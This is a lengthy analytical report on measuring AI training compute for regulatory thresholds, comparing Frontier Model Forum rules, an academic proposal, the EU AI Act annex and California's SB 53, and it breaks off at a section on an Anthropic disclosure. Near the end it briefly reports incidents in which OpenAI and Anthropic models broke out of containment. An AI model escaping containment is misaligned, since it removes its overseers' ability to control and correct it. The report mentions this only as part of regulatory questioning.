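The gap exists because the chips did far less arithmetic per hour. At their 16-bit peak they could have performed 3.6 × 10^23 operations in 101,000 hours, so utilisation was about 2 percent. In pretraining, a chip loads a set of weights from memory and applies it to thousands of tokens at once. A model writing an answer produces one token at a time, so the chip must read the weights again for every token and spends most of its time waiting for memory. Generating many answers together helps, but the benefit shrinks because some finish long before others. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5 to 20 percent for reinforcement learning in their main text and 1 to 10 percent in their appendix. R1-Zero's utilisation falls only within the appendix's range. Applying V3's 35 percent to R1-Zero's hours would overstate the compute about sixteenfold.

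Guessing the number of rollouts can cause an even larger error. Before DeepSeek disclosed the number, Epoch AI estimated 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP for R1-Zero, using the settings of an earlier DeepSeek project, which had 1,024 questions per step and 64 answers to each. Epoch AI warned that these settings were the most uncertain part of the calculation. The real number of answers per step was 128 times smaller. The GPU hours DeepSeek reported would have been enough to cast doubt on the estimate, because the chips could not have done that much computation in that time even at their full 16-bit peak.

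When a model does the grading, a report should list the compute used for grading separately. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, trained small models on mathematics problems with equal compute budgets and different ways of grading. When simple rules did the grading, the runs that earned the highest reward spent about 72 percent of their compute on updates. When a separate model with 7 billion parameters graded the reasoning, that share fell to about 44 percent because the grader used part of the budget. The exact shares depend on the setup, and Wilhelm and Kao adjusted only a small set of added weights. But their recommendation that developers publish the compute for rollouts, updates and grading separately, along with the total, applies more widely.

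*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) instead measures reinforcement learning in chip-hours, including one run of 100,000 hours on an 8-billion-parameter model. R1-Zero took about as many hours with 37 billion active parameters. Chip-hours include the time chips spend waiting, which a count of operations misses, but readers can't use them to tell whether a model has crossed a FLOP threshold unless the developer also reports the chip and its utilisation.

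### The growing share of reinforcement learning

In 2025, Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind argued that reasoning training makes total compute a worse guide to what a model can do. When the European Union drafted its AI law, pretraining took 90 to 99 percent of training compute, and more pretraining reliably produced stronger models. Reasoning training can add a lot of ability with little compute. Their main example is OpenAI's o1, which scored 77 percent on a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 48 percent for GPT-4o. They estimated that the extra training probably used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, although they were not certain that OpenAI had built o1 from GPT-4o.

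They also cite R1-Zero and put its reinforcement learning at a fifth of the base model's pretraining compute. DeepSeek's later disclosure shows that this figure is far too high, which strengthens the argument. The training raised R1-Zero's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, and it took about 4 percent as many hours as pretraining and an even smaller share of the operations. Epoch AI and its co-authors acknowledge that the same training would have achieved much less on a weak base model. They think compute can still help regulators choose which models to examine but needs to be combined with direct tests.

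Compute for reasoning training was reportedly growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. At that rate it would soon stop being a small addition, and some developers have since spent more than half of a model's training compute after pretraining. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that the company, which makes a popular programming tool, spent more compute on post-training than had gone into pretraining the base model. For the later Composer 2.5, Cursor reports that 85 percent of the compute went into additional training and reinforcement learning on top of Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. That is more than five times the compute of the base model, but Cursor does not report how much of it went into reinforcement learning alone.

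Small-scale experiments suggest a lower share. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that when a fixed budget is divided between pretraining and reinforcement learning, the best share for reinforcement learning rises from about 20 percent for a model with 50 million parameters to 28 percent for one with 680 million. Current leading models are so much larger that extending the trend to them would be risky.

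Reinforcement learning's share of training compute can depend heavily on the unit, as Reflection AI's Beam shows. Reinforcement learning took about 69 percent of Beam's chip-hours, if all the chips ran throughout. Assuming the same kind of chip as in pretraining, it would account for 63 percent of the operations if utilisation during reinforcement learning were 10 percent, but only about a quarter at R1-Zero's 2 percent.

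## The Frontier Model Forum's counting rules and the academic reply

A developer that counts operations for a regulator has to decide whether an 8-bit operation counts in full, and whether repeated or abandoned work counts at all. In 2024 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, published seven rules for such questions in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute. The Forum treats compute as a temporary stand-in for what a model can do, until regulators can base thresholds on capabilities directly. Several of its rules therefore follow from the principle that work doesn't count if it adds nothing to the final model's abilities.

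Heim and three co-authors build on these rules in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, though the Commission has made its own choices. They agree with the Forum on many points but use a different default, which is to count everything that contributes directly to the final model's weights. In doubtful cases, they count a computation if it updates those weights or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. They prefer a general test to a list of techniques because training methods change too quickly for a list to stay current.

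### Precision and method

The Forum counts every operation equally, whatever the number format, because it considers the number of operations the main driver of capability. Heim and his co-authors agree, writing that a model trained in 32-bit arithmetic performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of operations in 16-bit.

They depart from this rule for experimental models with one-bit weights, where they suggest that the formula's factor of 6 could fall as low as 0.16. They get this number by dividing 6 by about 38, the factor by which energy use falls. But the formula counts operations, not energy. If every weight is plus or minus one, the chip no longer has to multiply but still has to add, so at most half of the operations disappear and the factor can't fall below 3. With a factor of 0.16, a developer could report a run of 10^26 FLOP as 2.7 × 10^24.

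The Forum's second rule leaves the method to the developer. The Forum describes the formula based on the model's design as more precise and often preferable, but it also accepts chip-days multiplied by the chip's peak rate, with no allowance for utilisation. For the pretraining of three models discussed above, the two methods give very different totals:

| Model | Formula (FLOP) | Chip time × 16-bit peak (FLOP) | Ratio |
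|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 9.5 × 10^24 | 2.9 |
| Beam | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 7.8 |

The second method would put Llama above 10^26 and Beam above 10^25, while the formula puts each of them below. The method is still useful as a ceiling because chips can't exceed their peak rate. If a developer's total stays under a threshold even when its chips are assumed to run at full speed, no further calculation is needed. The Forum suggests roughly this use, for first assessments and for choosing which models need a closer look. The result would be misleading as a published total, because the size of the overstatement depends on how efficiently each developer used its chips.

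Heim and his co-authors would require both counts, with utilisation included in the one from the hardware. Across 23 models for which Epoch AI had enough data, the two differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. To decide whether a model crosses a threshold, they would take the geometric mean, which is the square root of the product of the two. (Their annex recommends the harmonic mean instead. For a gap of 1.4 the choice hardly matters, but for a tenfold gap the geometric mean is 3.2 times the lower count and the harmonic mean only 1.8 times.)

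Publishing both counts is a good idea, but averaging them is less convincing. For Beam, where the steady utilisation gives a hardware count 64 percent too high, the geometric mean would still be 28 percent above the formula. A large gap between the counts is more useful as a reason to look for a mistake.

### Recomputation

The Forum excludes recomputation because the repeated operations only regenerate information that the chip could have stored and don't make the model more capable.

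Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, measured how much time recomputation adds on NVIDIA's A100 chips. In one layer of a model with 22 billion parameters, repeating the whole forward pass added a third to the operations and raised the combined time of the forward and backward passes from 19.6 to 27.2 milliseconds, or 39 percent. They also developed a selective method, which repeats only the parts of attention that take up a lot of memory but need little arithmetic. For a model of GPT-3's design, with 175 billion parameters, this saved 70 percent of the memory for intermediate results and increased operations by only 2.7 percent.

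A model with 530 billion parameters, trained on 2,240 chips with full recomputation, reached 42.1 percent utilisation by the usual measure, which excludes repeated calculations. Including them would give about 56 percent, and multiplying the same chip time by that figure would make the compute total a third higher. The methods of Korthikanti and colleagues raised the usual measure to 54.2 percent by reducing the time the chips spent repeating work.

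Recomputation leaves the result the same, apart from possible rounding differences. If the repeated operations counted, two developers could train equivalent models on the same data and report totals a third apart because one had chips with more memory. The Forum is therefore right to exclude them from a proxy for capability. Read literally, the second question that Heim and his co-authors ask would include them, since the repeated results depend on the current weights and feed into the update, but the formula they recommend leaves them out.

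An inspector checking how chips were used needs the higher figure, which includes recomputation. Under an international agreement, a data centre's operator might have to show that its chips had no time left for a secret training run. The inspector would add up the declared uses and compare the total with what the chips could have done. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a declared run of 10^25 FLOP for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP because of recomputation. The difference of 5 × 10^24 FLOP is about one and a half times Beam's pretraining compute. Repeating the forward pass once would account for only two thirds of the difference, so the inspector would also need to know what the software repeated and how often.

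The difference that recomputation makes to the count can change within one model's training. Reflection AI needed no recomputation in Beam's pretraining but repeated the full forward pass in reinforcement learning on long texts. Developers choose how much to recompute, so they could report the executed operations with little extra work.

### Abandoned work

The Forum also leaves out branches and versions that a developer abandons, because the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them. Heim and his co-authors agree. They compare the lessons from such experiments to those from earlier research, whose compute no one counts toward a model's total either.

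Abandoned and experimental work can use much more compute than the final run. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) studied internal logs from the AI laboratory Kyutai, which spent nine months developing Moshi, a 7-billion-parameter speech model. The logs cover 3,534 training runs for the newer parts of the system. Training the final versions took less than 4 percent of the chip time. Design and tuning took 71 percent, debugging and failed runs almost 14 percent, and later checks of design choices and safety 11 percent.

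The ratio also varied within the project. Moshi builds on a fairly conventional text model, whose full development took about 6.5 times as much compute as its final training. For the main speech model, a much newer kind of system, López-Rauhut and colleagues put the ratio at around 40. An outsider therefore can't estimate a developer's total compute by multiplying the final run by a standard factor. Denain and Wu's company figures don't provide such a factor either, because they measure spending. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

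Whether a compute total should include abandoned work depends on what the total is for. Suppose one developer finds a training method after forty failed attempts and another copies it from the published paper. If both then train the same model, they have models with the same abilities that need the same precautions. Counting the failed attempts toward a capability threshold would make the first developer's model look more dangerous. But the final run's compute alone shows little about how much a developer is investing in new methods or how large a model it could train next.

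"Abandoned" also needs a careful definition. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* describes a team restarting a training run after a trillion tokens. If a new run starts from fresh weights, the Forum's rule excludes those tokens. If it starts from a saved copy of the model, the tokens up to that copy should count because they shaped the final weights.

### Models that teach other models

A developer can also abandon a model's weights but keep what the model learned, which the Forum's rule on composite systems doesn't handle well. The Forum treats several parts as one model only if the developer trained them together at some stage. If a developer joins separately trained models and then trains the combination further, all their compute counts. A chat model and a separately trained safety filter remain two models, even if users always use them together.

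The academic rule is sometimes more lenient than the Forum's when a developer combines separately trained models. Suppose a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into a mixture of experts and then trains it further. Under the Forum's rule, the training compute is at least 10^26 FLOP. Heim and his co-authors recommend counting only the largest of the ten, because the combined model mostly uses abilities that the separate models already have. They acknowledge that a developer could hide compute this way but say there is no evidence that this would become common.

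Beam is a harder case. Reflection AI first trained two specialised versions to act as teachers, one for reasoning and tasks that use tools and the other for helpfulness, safety and conversation. It then trained a third version, the student, by *distillation*, starting from a copy of the model saved before the teachers' specialised training. The student wrote answers, one of the teachers gave its probabilities for every possible next token, and training moved the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Reflection AI reports that the student broadly recovered the performance of both teachers.

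The reinforcement learning campaign that took most of Beam's chip-hours trained the first teacher, whose weights aren't part of the released model. A developer could therefore argue under the Forum's rules that the campaign belongs to a separate model or a discarded branch. But the Forum's reasoning supports counting the campaign, because information from the teacher reached the student.

Heim and his co-authors' framework has a similar gap. It counts the teacher's calculations on the student's answers, but not the teacher's earlier training if its weights no longer change. If Reflection AI had averaged the weights of its two specialised versions instead, the same framework would have counted the training of both. The campaign took between 1.1 and 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP at the 2 to 10 percent utilisation considered earlier, compared with 3.3 × 10^24 for pretraining. Even a proxy meant to track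 only capability should include this compute.

This problem extends beyond Beam. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* lists distillation, synthetic data and reward models among the methods that can use a lot of compute and make a model more capable but often go uncounted. Counting every teacher in full would also create problems. One large model might teach twenty small ones, and each would then appear to have used as much compute as the teacher. A developer that pays for another company's model may not know how much compute went into it. A reasonable compromise would be to count a teacher's training in full when the developer trained it mainly to produce the released model, and otherwise to name the teacher on a separate line.

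Counting rules could exempt safety training so that a threshold wouldn't discourage developers from doing more of it. Heim and his co-authors warn against this because safety techniques can also add abilities, and the two effects are often hard to separate. Beam's second teacher learned to be both helpful and safe, so any division of its compute would be arbitrary.

### Small omissions and multiple versions

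The Forum allows approximations that together change the total by less than 5 percent. Its examples include leaving out embeddings, normalization and the small networks that choose experts for each token. They don't include leaving out attention between tokens, which can change the total by less or more than 5 percent. Reflection AI estimates that attention made up about 2 percent of Beam's pretraining operations, partly because the model didn't compare tokens from different documents. For Llama 3.1 405B, Heim and his co-authors compare the simple count of 3.8 × 10^25 with a detailed one of 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of more than 6 percent. The 5 percent limit is also oddly strict compared with the Forum's second rule, which allows a method that overstates Beam's pretraining compute almost eightfold.

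Heim and his co-authors would let developers skip detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20 percent of the total. They chose this limit because it is close to the error that remains after averaging the two counts. But omissions always lower the total, whereas measurement errors can also raise it. A developer with a true total of 1.2 × 10^25 operations could leave out almost 20 percent and report about 9.6 × 10^24, just under the European threshold.

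A small amount of compute may also affect what a model can do. In one training stage of Tülu 405B, an open model from the research institute AllenAI, the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers. Heim and his co-authors estimate that this stage used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly one eighty-thousandth of the original model's training compute. It raised the average score on a set of tests from 58.2 to 61.2. Their proposal therefore lets the authority ask how much compute any technique used, even if the amount is small.

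The Forum's last rule applies when more than one version of the same base model exceeds a threshold. The developer would have to report only on the best version in a fixed period, such as six months. The Forum argues that assessing every version would be extremely expensive and add little information. This is a good reason to limit testing, but listing the compute for each version would take almost no effort. The developer may also choose what "best" means. The version with the highest general score is not necessarily the most dangerous, since another might know more about biology or refuse fewer harmful requests.

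### Itemised reports

Much of the disagreement comes from reporting two quantities as one number, and a developer could report them separately. The first is the computation that shaped the released model, including training any teacher models made for it but excluding recomputation and abandoned runs. The second is all the computation the chips performed for the project.

The first total should have separate lines for pretraining, later training and teacher models, with reinforcement learning divided into rollouts, updates and grading. The second total should add lines for recomputation, failed runs and experiments. A regulator could then add up the lines its law requires, and a researcher could compare two models even if their developers preferred different totals.

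The lines can use different units. Working out the operations in thousands of small experiments would be tedious, but a developer already knows how many chip-hours it used. Heim and his co-authors consider hardware information less sensitive than a model's design and the size of its training data, which the formula reveals. They also suggest accepting averages instead of logs for every chip, since a cluster of 100,000 chips has a hardware failure about every 30 minutes. For the final model, they propose that developers record the chips used in each phase, the utilisation, the duration, the model's design and the assumptions behind the count.

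Outsiders still have to take most of this on trust. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no existing threshold law comes with an independent technical way to verify reported compute or find undisclosed runs. Itemised figures at least let outsiders check the operations in each phase against the chip-hours. They would still miss a run that the developer left out entirely, unless they also knew how many chips the developer had and how long the chips ran.

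## The European Union's counting method for the 10^25 threshold

In the European Union, a developer's legal duties depend partly on its model's total training compute. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates *general-purpose* models, which can perform many tasks and be built into other products. It adds duties for models with *systemic risk*, whose advanced abilities could cause large-scale harm. The duties fall on the model's *provider*, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market under its own name.

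The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to tell whether a model belongs to either category, and an annex explains how to count its compute. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission enforces the Act and bases its decisions on the guidelines.

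### What depends on the total

The Commission generally considers a model general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. Exceptions are possible in both directions. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

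The Commission's draft had proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the two versions. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that some of its reference models, which universities and non-profits had trained purely for research, were unrepresentative. The eight models in the final annex have between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters, and the Commission estimates their training compute at 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

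The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP matches the capabilities of the most advanced models and therefore carries systemic risk. Its provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Companies reserve chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before pretraining begins and to notify it then if the estimate is above the threshold. In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Heim and his co-authors think developers typically know whether they will cross it one to three weeks before the final pretraining run. They suggest a fuller report after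 training and another once the model is final, because a regulator can't learn much about the risks of a model that doesn't exist yet.

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself if the modification takes more than a third as much compute as the original training. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP otherwise. In 2025 the Commission thought few modifications would be this large. Cursor put more than five times as much compute into Composer 2.5 as Moonshot had put into the base model, far above the one-third cutoff.

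The one-third rule leaves a gap. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another modifies it using 2.5 × 10^24 more. The total is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold, but the first company never trained anything above it. The second company added less than a third of the original compute, so it isn't a provider by this test. The Commission would have to rely on its more general test of whether the modification significantly changed the model's abilities or risks.

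### What a provider has to count

The annex defines training compute in two ways. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the provider counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating the weights. To determine whether a model has systemic risk, the provider counts the *cumulative* compute, which includes everything that contributed to the model's abilities. The Act's examples are pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. A single model can therefore have two correct totals, one for each threshold.

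*Synthetic data* is training material that a model has written. If the data isn't public, the provider counts all the computation used to generate it, including for material it discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts the computation for all 100. By this rule, Meta would have to count all 10 to 30 answers it generated per prompt for Llama 3.1. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. A provider close to the threshold could therefore lower its total by publishing its data.

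When a developer merges the weights of several models, or starts from existing weights, the compute that produced those weights counts too. This seems stricter than Heim et al.'s proposal to count only the largest of several merged models.

Providers may leave recomputation out of the count, along with work that only tests the model, such as *red-teaming*, in which people deliberately try to make it misbehave. They may also leave out research that improves the model only through what people learn from it. Training helper models doesn't count either, whether they grade answers during reinforcement learning or act as teachers in distillation.

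The exemption for teachers is hard to reconcile with the general rule that everything contributing to the model's abilities should count. Most of the chip-hours behind Reflection AI's Beam went into training a teacher, and Beam's official total would omit that training. This probably makes no legal difference for Beam, because pretraining and the teacher's training together took at most about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. But a company could train a teacher with 10^26 FLOP and release only a student. The student's total would include its own training and the compute used to generate the teacher's text for it, and could easily stay below 10^25 FLOP.

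### The two formulas

Providers can calculate training compute from the hardware or from the model's design, the same two methods that Epoch AI and other outside researchers use. The annex gives the hardware method as C = N × L × H × U, where C is training compute, N is the number of chips, L is the training time in seconds, H is each chip's peak rate and U is average utilisation. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider calculates each period separately and adds the results.

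Utilisation has to be the average over the whole time the chips were in use, which rules out figures for steady operation such as Beam's 21 percent. The annex doesn't define utilisation further, and a provider that used the "GPU utilization" shown by monitoring tools could more than double its total. Model FLOPs utilisation is the right choice because recomputation doesn't count towards the total.

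The formula based on the model's design multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass. For some large dense models, the Commission accepts the shortcut C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Providers of mixture-of-experts models must calculate the operations per pass instead. An operation counts the same in any number format, as it does under the Frontier Model Forum's rules.

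A footnote sets out when a model is large enough for the shortcut, but the condition seems to contain a mistake. It requires the model to have many more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in its context. For Llama's longest texts of 131,072 tokens, a twelfth is about 11,000, and any language model has more parameters than that. Kaplan and colleagues, whose paper the Commission cites for the formula, compared the context with the model's *width*. Llama's width is 16,384, which is 24 times a twelfth of its usual 8,192 tokens but only 1.5 times a twelfth of 131,072. If the footnote used width instead of parameters, providers could tell from the test that attention matters on long texts.

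One of the Commission's examples shows why a second count is useful. "Model H" has a billion parameters and used 370,000 H100 chip-hours. The Commission assumes 50 percent utilisation, which gives 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. By the shortcut, a model of that size would need about 108 trillion tokens to reach this total, three times as many as any other language model in the annex. Either Model H had an extraordinary amount of training text, or much of the chip time went into something else, or utilisation was far below 50 percent. The Commission lets providers use whichever method they like, so they don't have to compare the two counts.

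### The 30 percent margin

The provider's estimate has to be accurate, in the provider's best judgement, to within 30 percent of the reported figure. The Commission allows this margin because precise figures can be hard to get, especially before training is complete.

If a provider estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP with a 30% margin of error, the true total could be anywhere between 5.6 × 10^24 and 1.04 × 10^25. The provider still counts as below the threshold, because the guidelines tie notification to the estimate itself. For the same reason, a provider that estimates 1.2 × 10^25 has to notify even though its true total could be 8.4 × 10^24.

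The first provider could still be over the threshold, because its range extends past it, as does the range for any estimate above 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP. If every value in the range were equally likely, the chance of this would be about 8 percent. Later training is probably a bigger concern, since another 2 × 10^24 FLOP would bring its estimate up to the threshold. The Commission treats everything the same company does to a model after pretraining starts as part of that model's lifecycle, even after release, so providers below the threshold have to keep monitoring their compute.

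The provider should first check that its estimate includes planned reinforcement learning and any private synthetic data. Once training starts, it can replace planned figures with measured ones and compare the two formulas. It should also recalculate the total before approving each new round of training. If crossing the threshold becomes reasonably likely, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. Until then, it can talk to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The office encourages informal contact during training.

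The 30 percent margin allows for uncertainty, not deliberate under-reporting. A provider with a true total of 1.2 × 10^25 could report 9.3 × 10^24 and be within 30 percent of its reported figure. If it knew the true total, the reported figure would not be its best judgement, but an inspector could show this only from the provider's records.

The Commission expects providers to document their method, their assumptions and the uncertainty in the result. A notification has to give the total to two significant figures and describe how the provider arrived at it, including any approximations. Asking for a range as well would be more useful, because the second digit means little when the total may be off by 30 percent.

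### One project under three sets of rules

In a hypothetical project, the chips performed 1.2 × 10^25 operations. Before training began, a separate model wrote the synthetic data, which the developer kept private. The researchers learned from the discarded branches, but those branches contributed nothing else to the final model. The table gives the totals in units of 10^24 FLOP.

| Work | Performed | Forum's rules | 2025 academic rules | EU annex |
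|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Synthetic data | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Recomputation | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Discarded branches | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **12** | **8.5** | **7** | **8.5** |

All three totals are below the threshold, although the chips did more than 10^25 operations. The totals differ only because of synthetic data. The Forum's seven rules don't specifically cover it, but the table includes it in the Forum's total because the Forum wants to count work that makes the final model more capable. Heim and his co-authors count training material only if it depends on the current state of the model in training, so they exclude material written in advance. If the model had written the data itself between rounds of training, their total would also be 8.5.

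The EU total could rise or fall even if the amount of computation stayed the same. If the developer published the synthetic data, the total would fall to 7 × 10^24 FLOP. The discarded branches could raise it, because the annex doesn't name them and the closest exclusion is for research that helps only by teaching people something. If the developer had averaged the weights of those branches into the final model, their compute would count and the total would be 10.5 × 10^24 FLOP, above the threshold. A developer this close to 10^25 needs a record of what happened to each branch.

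The choice among the three rule sets changes the total by 1.5, while the 30 percent margin on the EU figure is about 2.6 in each direction. For this project, careful measurement therefore matters more than which rule set applies.

### Whether compute is the right test

Heim and his co-authors defend compute as a measure mainly on practical grounds. A developer can estimate it before training, and outsiders can check it without seeing the model's design. It also tracks cost, so the duties fall mostly on well-funded companies. They think every other measure does worse on these points, but acknowledge that newer training methods have weakened the link between compute and ability.

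The Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy. It prefers compute for now because compute combines model size and the amount of training data in a single number, and because providers can estimate it fairly easily. The Commission says it may add other criteria later, possibly including benchmarks. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, also accepts compute for the time being but asks for an alternative based on capabilities. The paper concedes that benchmarks don't yet offer enough legal certainty, since models soon reach the top scores and there are no standard methods.

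The Act provides for models that the threshold misclassifies. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 as having systemic risk if its abilities or impact are comparable to those of the most advanced models. The provider of a model above 10^25 can use benchmark results or forecasts to argue that the model isn't among the most advanced. Llama 3.1 405B is a plausible candidate, because it is above the threshold but now far behind the leading models. The provider has to make the case and remains subject to the extra duties until the Commission accepts its argument. It can't argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way to manage the risk, not as evidence that there is none.

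As training methods become more efficient, models just below a fixed threshold such as 10^25 become more capable, which is a reason to lower it. Heim and his co-authors nevertheless recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26. They argue that 10^25 captures too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that regulators should focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced. They suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year, or tying it to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of that run's compute.

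The Act's wording favours raising the threshold as models advance. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission has confirmed that this is not a fixed level. If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, it grows tenfold in about a year and a half, so a threshold set near the frontier soon falls behind it. However, models that fall below a raised threshold can still be dangerous. Regulators would then depend more on designating models individually, which requires finding and testing them first.

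Citing Politico, the Croatian news site tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* reported that a unit of 37 officials supervises the most advanced models. The unit may not have enough staff for this work. A low threshold gives it more models to follow, while a high one leaves it to find more of the risky models on its own.

Companies have also worried about the burden on smaller developers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* answers that the one-third rule exempts most companies that fine-tune or adapt models. Those that exceed the one-third threshold need to document only their changes and the new training data. Companies that build on a model with systemic risk can face a heavier burden, since a large enough modification also brings the duties to assess and reduce that risk. Counting the compute adds little work by comparison, since providers already have to track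 it to calculate their energy use, according to the lobbying paper.

### Changes and enforcement up to December 2026

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus. The unofficial guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists 11 changes, none of which concerns the 10^25 threshold. The amendments postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI but left the duties for general-purpose models in place. They also allow the AI Office to impose penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day that a breach continues.

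The official page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives their date as 18 July 2025. Mondaq's legal newsletter *EU AI Act News* gives 18 July 2026. Because the day and month match, this is probably an error in the year rather than the date of a new version.

The Commission's powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One group of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content. The article mentions no questions about how providers counted their compute.

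An independent scientific panel has advised the AI Office since June 2026. It contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had broken out of containment. The panel discussed its first areas of work at its meeting on 23 November. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* lists evaluations, loss of control, manipulation and several kinds of misuse, but not the compute threshold. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1 405B, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

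## California's 10^26 threshold and Anthropic's December 2026 statement

California's threshold is ten times higher than the European Union's and comes with much less guidance on how to count compute. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, defines a *frontier model* as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. New York and Illinois use the same number in similar laws that *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) traces to California's example.

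### What the definition counts

Under SB 53, a model's training compute includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". If a developer trains a base model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and then fine-tunes it three times, using 2 × 10^25 FLOP each time, the last version has a total of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and is a frontier model. Integer operations count as well as floating-point ones, and the definition does not adjust for precision.

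SB 53 has no counterpart to the EU's counting annex. It doesn't mention synthetic data, distillation teachers, recomputation or discarded runs. It also doesn't specify whether to count from the model or from the hardware, and it sets no margin of error. Recomputation happens inside the training run, so a literal count of operations would include it, although the Frontier Model Forum and the EU both let developers leave it out. The phrase "original training run" suggests a single run, which would exclude abandoned branches. The wording gives little guidance on synthetic data or distillation teachers.

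SB 53 also seems to leave a gap for companies that build on other companies' models. Suppose one company releases a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning. If the original run counts, the result is a frontier model at 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. But SB 53 defines a *frontier developer* as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than the threshold amount to train such a model, and neither company meets that definition. The law could then cover the model without imposing duties on any developer.

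A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a large enough training run. It must then publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents. If the company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise its risk assessments.

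These duties mostly apply to frontier models, not to everything a frontier developer makes. A company that has trained one model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and five with 8 × 10^25 must publish a transparency report only for the first. The report covers such things as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but it doesn't have to include the model's compute. If a developer decides that a model is below the threshold, the public never sees the calculation. This fits poorly with the "trust but verify" approach that Ziosi and colleagues see in the law, in which companies disclose their evidence and public bodies check it.

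### The tests for a new definition

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether the legislature should change the definition. The department had not published its first report by early December 2026.

The department must consider public comments and similar thresholds elsewhere, and align with any federal definition that suits the law's purposes. It must also aim for a definition that is simple to apply, that lets developers find out before training whether it covers them, and that outsiders can verify.

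Developers can determine early whether a model will meet a compute threshold, but the threshold is simple only if everyone agrees on what to count. It is also hard for outsiders to verify as long as developers keep their parameters, tokens and chip-hours secret. A revenue threshold is easier to check for companies that publish accounts, but revenue gives no information about any particular model. Outsiders can run benchmarks on a released model without the developer's help, but the results come too late for anyone who wants to know their duties before training.

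The department accepted public comments only until 1 June 2026. Six months later, Anthropic disclosed something that bears directly on the definition.

### What Anthropic disclosed

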